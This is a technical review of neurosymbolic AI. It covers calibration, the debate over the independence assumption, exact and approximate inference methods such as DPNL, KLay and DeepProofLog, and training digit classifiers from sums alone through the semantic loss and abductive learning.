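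In a second test, with simulated traffic, the researchers deliberately worsened calibration by adding noise to the sensors. Calibration for congested traffic fell from 0.985 to 0.556. The true average traffic flow under one lane policy was 248.2, and the estimate went from 4.75 too low to 9.55 too low as the noise increased. A statistical correction based on randomly assigned policies removed nearly all of this bias, but it works for averages over many cases, not for a single query.

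### Red, green or both

Even perfectly calibrated scores can give wrong answers if the program multiplies them when the events they describe are not independent. Suppose that exactly one lamp of a traffic light is on, and that a blurred photograph makes red and green equally likely. If the program has separate facts for the red and green lamps, each with probability 0.5, multiplication gives a probability of 0.25 that both are on and 0.25 that both are off.

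Changing the probabilities of the two facts doesn't help. If they are $r$ and $g$, "both on" has probability $rg$, which is zero only if $r$ or $g$ is 0, and "both off" has probability $(1-r)(1-g)$, which is zero only if $r$ or $g$ is 1. Both cases are therefore ruled out only when $(r, g)$ is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and then the colour is certain.

For a single traffic light there is an easy fix, which is to make red and green two labels of one annotated disjunction. A constraint that exactly one lamp is on also works, because deleting the two impossible cases leaves 0.5 for each colour. The harder cases are those in which the rules don't mention the dependence. Suppose that two images come from the same writer, whose 1s look like other people's 7s. The network gives each image a probability of 0.55 for a 1 and 0.45 for a 7, and both vectors are calibrated. But since the writer is consistent,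 the two digits are always the same:

| | sum 2 | sum 8 | sum 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct probabilities | **0.55** | 0 | 0.45 |
| independent vectors | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.20 |

Summing gives 8, which is impossible, while argmax gives 2, which is right 55 per cent of the time. Treating dependent facts as independent can therefore make summing worse than discarding the alternatives.

Independence can mean two different things here. Poole assumes that hypotheses are independent before anyone observes anything. Valentin and colleagues assume only that the variables are independent for each fixed input, which for the lamps means

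$$P(r, g \mid x) = P(r \mid x)\,P(g \mid x)$$

for every photograph $x$. This is a much weaker assumption. Imagine 100 clear photographs, half showing red and half green. Over the whole collection, each lamp is on half the time and the two are never on together, so they are strongly dependent. But for any one photograph the network returns probabilities close to 1 and 0, and multiplying them correctly gives "both on" a probability near 0. Dependence between labels is harmless if the input settles what the labels are. It causes errors when the input leaves doubt about several labels at once and resolving one would help to resolve another.

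### The dispute over the independence assumption

The example of the red and green lamps comes from *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), which criticises the assumption mainly for its effect on training. The constraint forbids both lamps from being on but allows both to be off. A network with independent outputs satisfies it with probability $1 - rg$. Training that rewards a high probability pushes $r$ or $g$ to zero, so the network becomes certain that one particular lamp is off, although nothing in the photograph supports this.

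They prove that this happens for constraints in general. Independent outputs satisfy a constraint with probability 1 only if they assign probability 0 or 1 to enough facts to guarantee it, whatever the other facts are. In the digit program, no two independent vectors can give the sum 4 probability 1 while giving more than one of the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) a nonzero probability. Each pair is a separate optimum, and training has to pass through worse solutions to move from one to another.

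A system can address this objection by conditioning on the constraint. If $r = g = 0.5$, ruling out "both on" leaves a probability of 1/3 for each of the three permitted cases, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but point out that training maximises the probability of the constraint before conditioning. That probability is only 0.75 here, so training moves the network away from these scores. Their objection therefore applies less to a classifier that was trained on labelled digits before being connected to a program with the right constraints.

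In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) blame the training data rather than the independence assumption. The criticism of independence considers only examples that satisfy the constraint, whereas DeepProbLog normally also learns from examples that violate it. They ran the traffic-light task in DeepProbLog, using an image of a 1 for a lamp that is on and an image of a 0 for one that is off. Each pair of images was labelled only as permitted or not. With both kinds of examples, the independent networks learned to recognise all four combinations almost perfectly. Without the violating examples, the networks classified both lamps as off for every input.

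A single network with one output for each of the four combinations did worse, although it can represent any dependence. It assigned all permitted inputs to the same combination, whichever had a higher probability early in training.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the traffic-light task is too easy. Only one combination violates the rule, so a violation always means that both lamps are on. They propose a task in which the network is told only whether two images, each a 0 or a 1, show different digits. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout doesn't change this feedback. All 20 of their independent networks learned to tell whether the digits differed, but 11 had swapped 0 and 1.

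A network that represented this doubt would give each digit a probability of 0.5 of being 1. With independent outputs, all four pairs then get 0.25, and "different" has a probability of 0.5 for every input, so the outputs no longer show whether the digits differ. A joint distribution can give (0, 1) and (1, 0) a probability of 0.5 each, so that "different" still has a probability of 1.

The researchers compared several networks on both tasks. The "spreading" objective in the table rewards a network for giving equal probabilities to all pairs that fit the feedback. Every network in the table answered at least 99.7 per cent of the questions correctly, so they differ only in how they read the digits. Both columns for each task are percentages.

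| Network and objective | traffic lights: digits correct | traffic lights: ECE | same or different: digits correct | same or different: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent, usual | 99.87 | 0.22 | 45.01 | 54.96 |
| one output per pair, usual | 69.32 | 29.74 | 53.55 | 45.03 |
| one output per pair, spreading | 75.73 | 0.77 | 45.61 | 6.62 |
| one digit after the other, usual | 99.91 | 0.09 | 45.00 | 54.97 |
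| one digit after the other, spreading | 88.83 | 14.98 | 50.99 | 10.24 |

With the usual objective, the joint networks were about as overconfident on the second task as the independent ones, so a joint distribution alone doesn't produce calibrated digit probabilities. The spreading objective fixed this, but on the traffic-light task it lowered digit accuracy for the network that reads one digit after the other, because it rewards uncertainty even when the images could resolve it. No combination in the table did best on both tasks.

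The two sides therefore largely answer different questions. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires show that independent outputs don't prevent learning when the feedback determines the labels. Van Krieken and colleagues consider feedback that leaves the labels uncertain, and show that independent outputs can't represent that uncertainty and still give the right answers.

### Added facts and joint distributions

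Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires also argue that independence doesn't limit what DeepProbLog can express, since the program can build dependent atoms out of independent facts. This is Poole's remedy of inventing a hypothesis to explain the dependence. For the writer with ambiguous digits, it looks like this:

```
0.55::writes_ones.
digit(image1, 1) :- writes_ones.
digit(image2, 1) :- writes_ones.
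digit(image1, 7) :- \+ writes_ones.
digit(image2, 7) :- \+ writes_ones.
```

The sums 2 and 14 now get the correct probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The `digit` atoms are now outcomes, and the only abducible is the writer's habit. Its probability has to come from a network that sees both images. The programmer also has to know about the dependence in advance. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that added facts solve the problem in principle, but note that people usually test these systems on fixed programs that lack these facts.

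An ensemble is a generic version of the same remedy. Several independent networks each read the images, and the system averages their joint distributions. The added fact then specifies which network to trust. The number of networks needed to cover every reading that fits a constraint can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models represent the dependence between digits inside the network. They fill in the digits step by step and treat them as independent only within a step. Van Krieken and colleagues' training objective for these models also rewards variety among the readings. One version measures variety among readings that fit the known sum, and the other measures it among all readings.

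The table compares them with DeepProbLog and BEARS, an ensemble of DeepProbLog networks, on the two ambiguous variants of digit addition. All figures are percentages.

| | DeepProbLog | BEARS | diffusion, all readings | diffusion, fitting readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half: sums correct | 98.24 | 99.19 | 99.12 | 99.10 |
| Half: digits correct | 42.76 | 43.26 | 79.41 | 71.16 |
| Half: ECE of digits | 69.40 | 36.81 | 37.93 | 4.62 |
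| Even-Odd: sums correct | 70.77 | 92.02 | 97.52 | 98.27 |
| Even-Odd: digits correct | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 20.33 |
| Even-Odd: ECE of digits | 81.04 | 28.82 | 20.91 | 2.62 |

On Half, DeepProbLog got nearly all sums right while misreading most digits with high confidence, so a user who checked only the sums would not notice the misread digits. The second diffusion model had by far the best calibration. On Even-Odd, it read only a fifth of the digits correctly, but its probabilities reflected this low accuracy.

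The large difference between the two diffusion models suggests that much of the improvement comes from the training objective, since both can represent dependent digits. On test data unlike the training data, the second model's calibration error rose to 11.17 on both variants. (The figures and their error margins are identical, so one may be a copying mistake.)

The advantage was smaller on real dashcam images, where networks recognise objects and rules determine what a car may do. The calibration error was 38.89 for DeepProbLog, 18.86 for the diffusion model and 16.00 for BEARS, but DeepProbLog had the best F1 score for the permitted actions. On the ordinary addition of two four-digit numbers, where each image determines its digit, the diffusion model got 92.49 per cent of the sums right and an approximate method with independent outputs got 92.56. A joint distribution therefore helps mainly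 where the images or the feedback are consistent with several readings. However, it requires the system to estimate the most probable outcome from samples instead of calculating it exactly.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling takes much less work than building a new kind of network, and it can work well. *BALAR* (2026) applies it to the probabilities that a language-model agent assigns to possible answers. On a medical task, the models were overconfident, and scaling reduced their ECE by a factor of 1.4 to 6.0. On another task, the models were underconfident according to the same method. A temperature fitted on one task can therefore worsen calibration on another.

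*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests whether the probabilities that language models give to statements obey logical constraints. On the spatial exclusivity constraint, Gemma-3-12B scored 18.5, 44.4 or 59.4 depending on the calibration method. Scores for consistency under negation were poor with every method.

Neither work passes the recalibrated probabilities through a logic program, and there seems to be no published measurement of how recalibrating a network changes the accuracy or calibration of a program's outcomes. The arithmetic does show that temperature scaling can't add a missing dependence. It also can't correct a network that has swapped 0 and 1, because the wrong digit remains the most probable, with a probability of at least 0.5. Flattening the vectors to 0.5 would make the program's answers useless as well.

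An alternative is to report sets of possible answers instead of probabilities. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use held-out examples to choose how many candidates to keep, so that the set contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90 per cent. This works even if the network's scores are poorly calibrated, provided that new inputs resemble the held-out ones. They build one set for the abducibles and one for the outcomes, then remove whatever doesn't fit the rules. If the digit pairs in the first set are (1, 1) and (2, 1) and the sums in the second are 3 and 4, only the pair (2, 1) and the sum 3 remain.

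Removing candidates makes the sets less reliable, because an error in either set can now eliminate the right answer. If two sets are each guaranteed to include the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee falls to 80 per cent after the removal, provided the rules are correct. On chest X-rays, where the outcome is the number of symptoms present, DeepProbLog's single best answer was right 72 per cent of the time. The sets contained 1.6 numbers on average and included the right one 88 per cent of the time.

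When a network is poorly calibrated, the sets are large. On Even-Odd, the digit set had to include all 100 possible pairs before the rules reduced it to about 12, and the reduced set contained the right pair only 90 per cent of the time. The method also needs held-out examples with labelled digits, which many of these systems were designed not to need.

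## The cost of summing over assignments

Even with perfect probabilities, a system has to add them up, and this can take far longer than deriving one answer. The running example has only nine assignments, but adding two N-digit numbers involves 2N images with ten possible labels each, so there are $10^{2N}$ assignments. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (Valentin, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the minimum number of operations needed to enumerate them all.

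Checking one assignment is easy, since it only requires adding two numbers. At a million assignments per second, checking them all takes 100 seconds for two four-digit numbers, but over 300 years for two eight-digit numbers. Thresholding requires checking only one assignment.

### What #P-hard means

Going through every assignment is the slowest method, but no known method is fast for all programs. Here "fast" means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Weighted model counting is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), which means that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class #P. This class contains questions of the form "how many solutions are there?", where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The better-known class NP contains the matching questions of the form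 "is there a solution?".

Computing the probability of an outcome involves counting. If each of $n$ yes-or-no abducibles has probability 1/2, every assignment has probability $1/2^n$, so multiplying the outcome's probability by $2^n$ gives the number of assignments from which the rules derive it. For the burglar alarm, that number is 3/4 × 4 = 3.

Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is trivial. Any single explanation shows that an outcome is possible, but the number of assignments that lead to it depends on how all the explanations overlap. Counting them is #P-hard even if someone supplies the full list of explanations. (The search for the single best assignment is not always easy either. In general it is NP-hard.)

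#P-hardness doesn't specify how many steps a problem takes. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm can count solutions as well as find them. If clauses have a fixed maximum length and there are $n$ variables, its running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 to a power at most proportional to $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. That power grows slightly more slowly than $n$ itself. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) counts solutions too. Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis have lost their support, but #P-hardness never depended on it, and neither algorithm runs in polynomial time.

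The refutation doesn't make the sums in this field any faster to compute. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the refutation's own parameters to calculate when OpenAI's algorithm outperforms trying every assignment. Even the better of its two versions doesn't outperform it on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store.

### Adding with a carry

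#P-hardness is a statement about the worst case, and addition is far from the worst case. Suppose that two two-digit numbers add up to 63. Of the 10,000 possible readings of the four images, 64 have this sum. But nobody needs to list them, because the units and the tens can be dealt with separately, as in school arithmetic. The units digits must add up to 3, or to 13 with a carry of 1. The tens digits must then add up to 6 or 5 respectively. If $U_s$ and $T_s$ are the probabilities that the units and the tens digits add up to $s$, then

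$$P(63) = U_3\,T_6 + U_{13}\,T_5$$

The same method works for numbers of any length. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the probability vectors for the two digits in column $i$, counted from the right, and $s_i$ the digit that the sum must have there. Let $f_i(c)$ be the probability that all columns before $i$ come out right and pass on a carry of $c$. Then

$$f_{i+1}(c') = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}} f_i(c) \sum_{x + y + c \,=\, s_i + 10c'} p_i(x)\, q_i(y)$$

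with $f_0(0) = 1$ and $f_0(1) = 0$. Once the carry and the first digit are fixed, only one second digit fits, so each column needs just 20 products. Two 500-digit numbers take about 10,000 of these instead of $10^{1000}$ assignments.

This shortcut, known as dynamic programming, works because the images are independent and each column depends on the earlier ones only through the carry. A program that first builds the two complete numbers and then adds them gives the same outcomes with the same probabilities, but it doesn't represent the carry explicitly. The amount of computation therefore depends on the structure of the problem and on whether the program makes that structure explicit.

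### Branching with an oracle

Graph problems usually have no equivalent of the carry. Suppose each possible connection between seven points exists with some probability, and we want to know whether a path leads from the first point to the last. Checking one graph takes almost no time, but there are 49 possible connections and so $2^{49}$ graphs. DeepProbLog would first collect all explanations, here all possible paths, in one logical formula. In a dense graph, the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of points, so the formula may become too large before the system has calculated any probability.

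Valentin and colleagues designed DPNL to avoid building that formula. It chooses one abducible or one image at a time, tries each of its values, and stops as soon as the outcome is settled. A procedure that they call an oracle makes that decision. It receives a partial assignment and a target outcome, and returns one of three results:

- 1, if every way of completing the assignment gives the outcome;
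- 0, if no way of completing it does;
- undecided, in which case DPNL fixes another value.

For a partial assignment $v$ that the oracle can't decide, DPNL chooses an open variable $X$ and calculates

$$P(v) = \sum_y P(X = y)\; P(v \text{ with } X = y)$$

In the alarm program, setting `burglary` to true determines the outcome, so DPNL branches on `earthquake` only when `burglary` is false. The branches for different values are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added without correcting for overlap.

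For the sum 2 in the running example, DPNL can discard the branches in which image 1 shows a 2 or a 3, because image 2 shows at least a 1. Two oracle calls therefore rule out six of the nine assignments. With multi-digit numbers, a wrong pair of units digits rules out every choice of the remaining digits.

An oracle can run the program on the partial assignment and return "undecided" if the program needs a value that isn't fixed yet. For DeepProbLog programs without negation, a stronger oracle makes two deductions. It returns 1 if the rules derive the query from the facts fixed so far, and 0 if they can't derive it even when every open fact counts as true. On the graph, it checks for a path among the connections fixed as present, then checks again with all the open ones added.

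Valentin and colleagues prove that DPNL returns the exact probability as long as the oracle's definite results are correct and it gives one for every complete assignment. An oracle that returns "undecided" too often only makes DPNL slower. A more powerful oracle may also be slow, so DPNL can try a faster one first.

### Bounds that close on the answer

The search can also stop early. ApproxDPNL keeps a lower bound on the outcome's probability, which starts at 0, and an upper bound, which starts at 1. Whenever the oracle finds that a region leads to the outcome, the region's probability is added to the lower bound. If the region can't lead to the outcome, its probability comes off the upper bound. For the sum 4, going through the assignments from most to least probable gives:

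| Digits | Probability | Sum | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.200 | 2 | 0 | 0.800 |
| (2, 1) | 0.160 | 3 | 0 | 0.640 |
| (3, 1) | 0.140 | 4 | 0.140 | 0.640 |
| (1, 2) | 0.120 | 3 | 0.140 | **0.520** |
| (2, 2) | 0.096 | 4 | 0.236 | 0.520 |
| (3, 2) | 0.084 | 5 | 0.236 | 0.436 |
| (1, 3) | 0.080 | 4 | 0.316 | 0.436 |
| (2, 3) | 0.064 | 5 | 0.316 | 0.372 |
| (3, 3) | 0.056 | 6 | **0.316** | **0.316** |

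After four assignments, the probability must be between 0.14 and 0.52. The midpoint, 0.33, is at most 0.19 away from the correct value. A user who wants an error of at most $\epsilon$ can stop when the interval is no wider than $2\epsilon$ and take the midpoint. A user who wants to be within a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ of the correct value can stop once the upper bound is at most $(1+\epsilon)^2$ times the lower one and take the square root of their product. Under this rule, with $\epsilon = 0.4$, the search would stop after six assignments and return 0.321.

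Finding the most probable sum can take longer than estimating one probability. After eight of the nine assignments, the same procedure puts the probability of the sum 3 between 0.280 and 0.336 and that of the sum 4 between 0.316 and 0.372, so the intervals still overlap. If both vectors were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the first assignment alone would put the probability of the sum 2 above 0.96 and end the search. The search is therefore slowest for uncertain vectors, where summing over assignments is also most likely to change the answer.

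### How far DPNL gets

Valentin and colleagues first tested the reasoning on its own, using randomly generated probabilities instead of a network's outputs. On multi-digit addition, ProbLog timed out when N was 7 or more, while DPNL still solved problems in that range. On graphs, ProbLog was faster with up to five points, but with seven or more only DPNL finished, and only with the stronger oracles.

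They then trained digit classifiers from the sums alone. The table gives the percentage of correct sums and, in brackets, the average reasoning time per training example in seconds. A dash means training exceeded the time limit, which was 24 hours for up to four digits and 48 hours for eight.

| | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0 (0.030) | 87.4 (0.478) | 83.2 (6.134) | – |
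| DPNL, error limit | 90.6 (0.006) | 87.3 (0.043) | 82.2 (0.666) | – |
| DPNL, time limit | 91.2 (0.006) | 86.4 (0.027) | 82.7 (0.265) | 72.3 (1.945) |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0 (0.478) | – | – | – |
| Scallop, k = 3 | 82.6 (0.024) | 75.2 (0.952) | – | – |
| A-NeSI | 89.5 (0.021) | 77.1 (0.022) | 65.8 (0.027) | 70.2 (0.035) |

DPNL and DeepProbLog calculate the same probabilities and reach the same accuracy at N = 2, but DPNL is 16 times as fast. DPNL's accuracy falls with longer numbers because there are more digits to misread. If misreadings rarely cancel out, all three exact results correspond to reading about 97.7 per cent of digits correctly.

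Each extra digit multiplied the running time of exact inference by 13 to 16. This fits how the search works, because the number of digit combinations with a given sum grows tenfold per digit. DPNL discards combinations that can't give the required sum, but it follows each of the others separately, even when two have reached the same column with the same carry. The method with the carry would merge those two.

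At N = 8, only the version with a time limit finished, and its results had a standard deviation of 26 points across runs. Nine runs at about 80 per cent and one complete failure would produce a similar spread.

A correct interval can also be too wide to help. When the task was to judge whether a four-by-four Sudoku grid of digit images was valid, a time limit of 0.05 seconds per grid gave 50 per cent accuracy, which is chance level. Accuracy rose to 82 per cent at 0.07 seconds and 88 per cent at 0.08. Exact reasoning reached 91 per cent but took 45 minutes per run instead of 5. On nine-by-nine grids, exact reasoning timed out. The time-limited version got 75.7 per cent right, compared with 72.3 per cent for A-NeSI with the same pretrained classifier.

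In a test with leaf images, a network predicted each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a decision tree used these to identify it as one of 11 species. DPNL got 80.8 per cent right after about 10 minutes of computing, exact Scallop 76.9 per cent after 56 minutes, and DeepProbLog 43.3 per cent after 62 minutes. All three calculate the exact sum, so the differences in accuracy must come from how the networks were trained. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the inference methods, and only the times indicate how much computing inference takes.

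### Faster hardware and better code

Another way to save time is to run the same calculation faster. This suits DeepProbLog's reusable circuits, which are #P-hard to compile but can then be evaluated in time proportional to their size. Earlier systems usually evaluated a circuit one node at a time. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) sorts the nodes into layers so that a graphics processor can evaluate each layer in parallel.

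On a path-finding task with 12-by-12 maps and a circuit of about 1.1 million nodes, this cut the time for a batch of 128 examples from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. The neural network needed 2.8 milliseconds for the same batch, so the logic no longer took longer than the network. One pass through the training data for single-digit addition took 1.3 seconds, compared with 242 seconds for DeepProbLog.

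The results remain exact, but computing them requires building the circuit first. For addition, the circuit grew from 776 nodes with one digit per number to 12,660 with two and 1,015,867 with three. In a later comparison with a 24-hour limit, KLay timed out on four-digit numbers.

*Lobster* runs programs written in Scallop's language on graphics processors. Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues (2025) measured an average speedup of 5.3 times over Scallop on eight tasks. On long RNA sequences it was often about a hundred times as fast, though on the shortest sequence it was 40 per cent slower. For most of the tasks, Lobster used Scallop's approximation, keeping only the best explanation of each atom, which gives at best a lower bound on the atom's probability. ProbLog, which calculates exact probabilities, hit the two-hour limit on all but one of the probabilistic tasks.

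NeurASP was slow partly because of its code. Rader and Russo noticed that the solver's list of models depends only on the outcome, so 30,000 training examples of single-digit addition need only 19 solver calls instead of 30,000. They also replaced loops with array operations. These changes cut training time for addition from 10 minutes to 27 seconds. For adding the values of four playing cards, the time fell from an estimated 100 days or more to 18 hours.

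The new version still lists every model, and its results are exact. Each card total has about 40,000 models on average, out of 52⁴ ≈ 7.3 million combinations of cards. Each card has one of 52 values, and the rules add these one by one, so a running total could serve the same purpose as the carry. Computing the probability of each running total after every card would take about 16,000 products, which would cover all possible final totals.

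An even simpler case is the question whether a list of digit images contains a 3. With 20 images, NeurASP fails because there are millions of models or more. If $p_i$ is the probability that image $i$ shows a 3, the answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{20} (1 - p_i)$$

which takes 20 multiplications. Faster code can't make up for an enumeration that the problem doesn't require.

### Probabilities of derivations

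In *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025), the number on a rule is instead the probability that a prover uses it for the next step. A neural network computes these numbers from everything that remains to be proved. A derivation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and a query's probability is the sum over all successful derivations. Since the prover makes one choice at a time, two derivations can't both happen, so the sum needs no correction for overlaps.

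However, the result may no longer be the probability that the query is true. If either a burglary or an earthquake could set off an alarm, the alarm has two derivations, and their probabilities depend on which rule the prover tends to choose. The difference need not matter for digit addition, because each derivation assigns one digit to each image, and any two derivations differ on at least one image.

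If the number of different intermediate goals is small enough, the system uses dynamic programming, which is exact under the system's own definition. Otherwise, it samples derivations and learns from them which steps to take. The table shows the percentage of correct sums, with training time in minutes in brackets. A dash marks runs that exceeded 24 hours.

| | N = 4 | N = 15 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
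|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProofLog, dynamic programming | 94.0 (25) | 80.8 (42) | 37.8 (106) | 6.0 (469) |
| DeepProofLog, learned search | 93.5 (26) | 76.9 (50) | 0.0 (283) | 0.0 (865) |
| A-NeSI | 92.6 (70) | 75.9 (917) | – | – |
| EXAL (sampling) | 91.8 (32) | 73.3 (145) | – | – |
| Scallop | 92.3 (74) | – | – | – |
| KLay | – | – | – | – |

An accuracy of 6 per cent at N = 500 corresponds to about 99.7 per cent per digit, since all 1,000 digits must be right. Jiao and colleagues remark that standard tests like this one only seem to involve a huge search, and that a suitable encoding makes them manageable.

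The learned search trains about as fast on short numbers, but it gets no sums right from N = 100 on, and it is not guaranteed to find the important derivations. It is more useful where a full search is infeasible. On a collection of family relations, it evaluated 12,334 ground atoms and rules, while a method that creates them in advance produced 181,095 for proofs of depth three.

### Sampling and learned estimates

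A-NeSI, an earlier system by van Krieken and colleagues, trains a second neural network to predict the result of the reasoning. In Valentin and colleagues' tests with eight-digit numbers, it took 0.014 to 0.035 seconds per example, while DPNL with a time limit took 1.9 seconds. A-NeSI provides no bounds, so a user can't tell how far a particular prediction is from the exact probability. Its accuracy depends heavily on training. At N = 4, it reached 65.8 per cent in Valentin and colleagues' short training runs but 92.6 per cent in Jiao and colleagues' runs.

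Sampling is simpler. The system draws a digit for each image from the network's vector, runs the rules on the result, and counts how often each outcome occurs. This needs only one cheap deduction per sample, and the error is predictable. With 1,000 samples, the estimate for the sum 4 in the running example has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.316 \times 0.684}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

For an outcome with the same probability, the standard error would be the same with 200 images as with two. Unlike DPNL's interval, the standard error gives a statistical guarantee, which an unlucky set of samples can violate.

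Sampling works badly for rare outcomes. If an untrained network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, any particular sum of two eight-digit numbers has a probability of at most $10^{-8}$. The system would have to draw at least 100 million samples, on average, to see the correct sum once.

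## Training the network from outcomes alone

Several networks in these tests learned to read digits without labels for individual digits. They were trained on pairs of images labelled only with the correct sum, so all feedback reached them through the addition rule. A sum of 4 leaves three pairs of digits possible, but it still changes the probability of each digit, and that change can be used to train the network.

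### From a known sum to a gradient

Suppose the two images of the running example come with the label "the sum is 4". The network gives this sum a probability of 0.316, and training should raise it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability,

$$L = -\ln 0.316 \approx 1.15$$

which would be 0 if the network were certain of the right sum.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that image 1 shows $i$, and $q_j$ the probability that image 2 shows $j$. The circuit computes $P = p_1q_3 + p_2q_2 + p_3q_1$, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $p_i$ is $-q_{4-i}/P$. Following the chain rule back through softmax to the raw score $s_i$ gives

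$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = p_i - \frac{p_i\, q_{4-i}}{P}$$

The fraction is the posterior, meaning the probability of digit $i$ once the sum is known. The gradient is therefore the prediction minus the posterior:

| Image 1 | digit 1 | digit 2 | digit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction | 0.400 | 0.320 | 0.280 |
| posterior, given the sum 4 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.443 |
| gradient | +0.147 | +0.016 | −0.163 |

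Training moves each score against its gradient, so the score for 3 goes up and the score for 1 goes down. Training on labelled digits uses the same formula but replaces the posterior with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The formula holds for any program in which the images have independent vectors.

The posterior can be wrong about a particular pair. If image 1 shows a 1, this step makes the network worse at reading it, and training on other pairs has to correct the error. Some sums are much more informative than others. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 1/3 learns nothing from a sum of 4, because the posterior for each digit is also 1/3 and the gradient is zero. A sum of 2 has only one explanation, so it trains the network as well as two hand-labelled images would. The network can learn 1s from sums of 2 and 3s from sums of 6, after which a sum of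 3 with a recognisable 1 identifies the other digit as a 2.

### One explanation instead of all of them

Abductive learning, the approach behind Dai and colleagues' equation system, trains on a single explanation. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training loop. The network predicts labels, and the system checks whether they give the known outcome. If they don't, the system lists the label combinations that would, picks the one the network currently considers most probable, and trains the network on it as if it were correct.

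For the sum 4, that combination is (3, 1). The gradient for image 1 becomes +0.40, +0.32 and −0.72, so the push towards 3 is more than four times as strong as before. Subtracting the gradient from the raw scores once raises the probability of a 3 from 0.28 to 0.53, compared with 0.33 when training uses all three explanations. Yet the network's outputs give (3, 1) a probability of only 0.44 of being correct, given the sum.

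Hu and colleagues describe the danger as a vicious cycle, in which a wrong choice becomes a training label and makes the same wrong choice more likely next time. The risk grows with the number of candidates. If a pair of two-digit numbers adds up to 86, there are 87 possible combinations, and an untrained network's outputs are no good basis for preferring any of them.

Training on all explanations also tends to settle on one, but more slowly. Suppose we know that image 1 shows a 2 or a 3. The gradients for these digits are −0.213 and −0.187, so both scores rise, but the score for 2 started higher and rises more. The gap grows with every step unless other examples counteract this. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026) cites a proof of this winner-take-all behaviour for softmax regression and notes that a different loss can preserve the ratio between the acceptable labels.

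### Training through rules that have no gradient

A thresholded program can't train its network in the same way. If the vector for image 1 changes from (0.40, 0.32, 0.28) to (0.39, 0.32, 0.29), the top label is still 1 and the program still derives the sum 2. The outcome can change only when a different label gets the highest score, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The system can detect that 2 is the wrong sum, but the derivative doesn't show which scores to adjust.

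Abduction gets around this by starting from the correct outcome. Tsamoura and Michael built a system called NeuroLog that trains in four steps:

1. Run the network on the input and keep its whole output vector.
2. Abduce every explanation of the known outcome.
3. Join the explanations with "or", and compute the weighted model count of the resulting formula, with the network's outputs as weights.
4. Take the negative logarithm of the count as the loss, and adjust the network by its gradient.

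This loss is called the semantic loss. For the two images it is 1.15, the same as before. The system never differentiates the rules, because they only supply the list of explanations. It can store that list for reuse, as DeepProbLog does with its circuits. Three formulas, for *safe*, *draw* and *mate*, cover every chess board.

Designers also use the semantic loss as a penalty when training a network that predicts the outcome directly. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that such a network doesn't use the rules after training, so its answers can break them.

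When NeuroLog answers a question, it takes the top labels and deduces the outcome from them, just like any other thresholding system. The method of training and the method of answering are therefore separate choices:

| System | Trains on | Answers from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | all explanations | all assignments |
| NeurASP | all explanations | the best assignment |
| NeuroLog | all explanations | the top labels |
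| abductive learning | one explanation | the top labels |

NeuroLog can also restrict training to the explanations closest to the network's prediction. Suppose the network predicts a queen, a bishop and the black king on the chess board from the first example, but the label is *draw*. Replacing the bishop with a rook is enough to explain a draw, so NeuroLog trains the network to make that correction and keep its other predictions.

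### The comparison from 2020

Tsamoura and Michael compared NeuroLog with three other systems, using 3,000 training samples and ten runs per task. In the MATH(n) task, the input is an arithmetic expression made of n images of digits and operators, and the label is its result. The table gives the average percentage of correct outcomes.

| Task | NeuroLog | DeepProbLog | NeurASP | abductive learning |
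|---|---|---|---|---|
| sums in a two-by-two grid | 91.7 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 75.5 |
| MATH(3) | 95.0 | 93.4 | 27.5 | 69.7 |
| MATH(5) | 92.2 | timeout | 18.2 | 6.1 |
| is a given digit among five images? | 95.4 | timeout | timeout | 49.0 |
| chess, occupied cells given | 93.9 | – | 19.7 | 44.3 |
| chess, occupied cells unknown | 94.1 | – | timeout | 0.3 |

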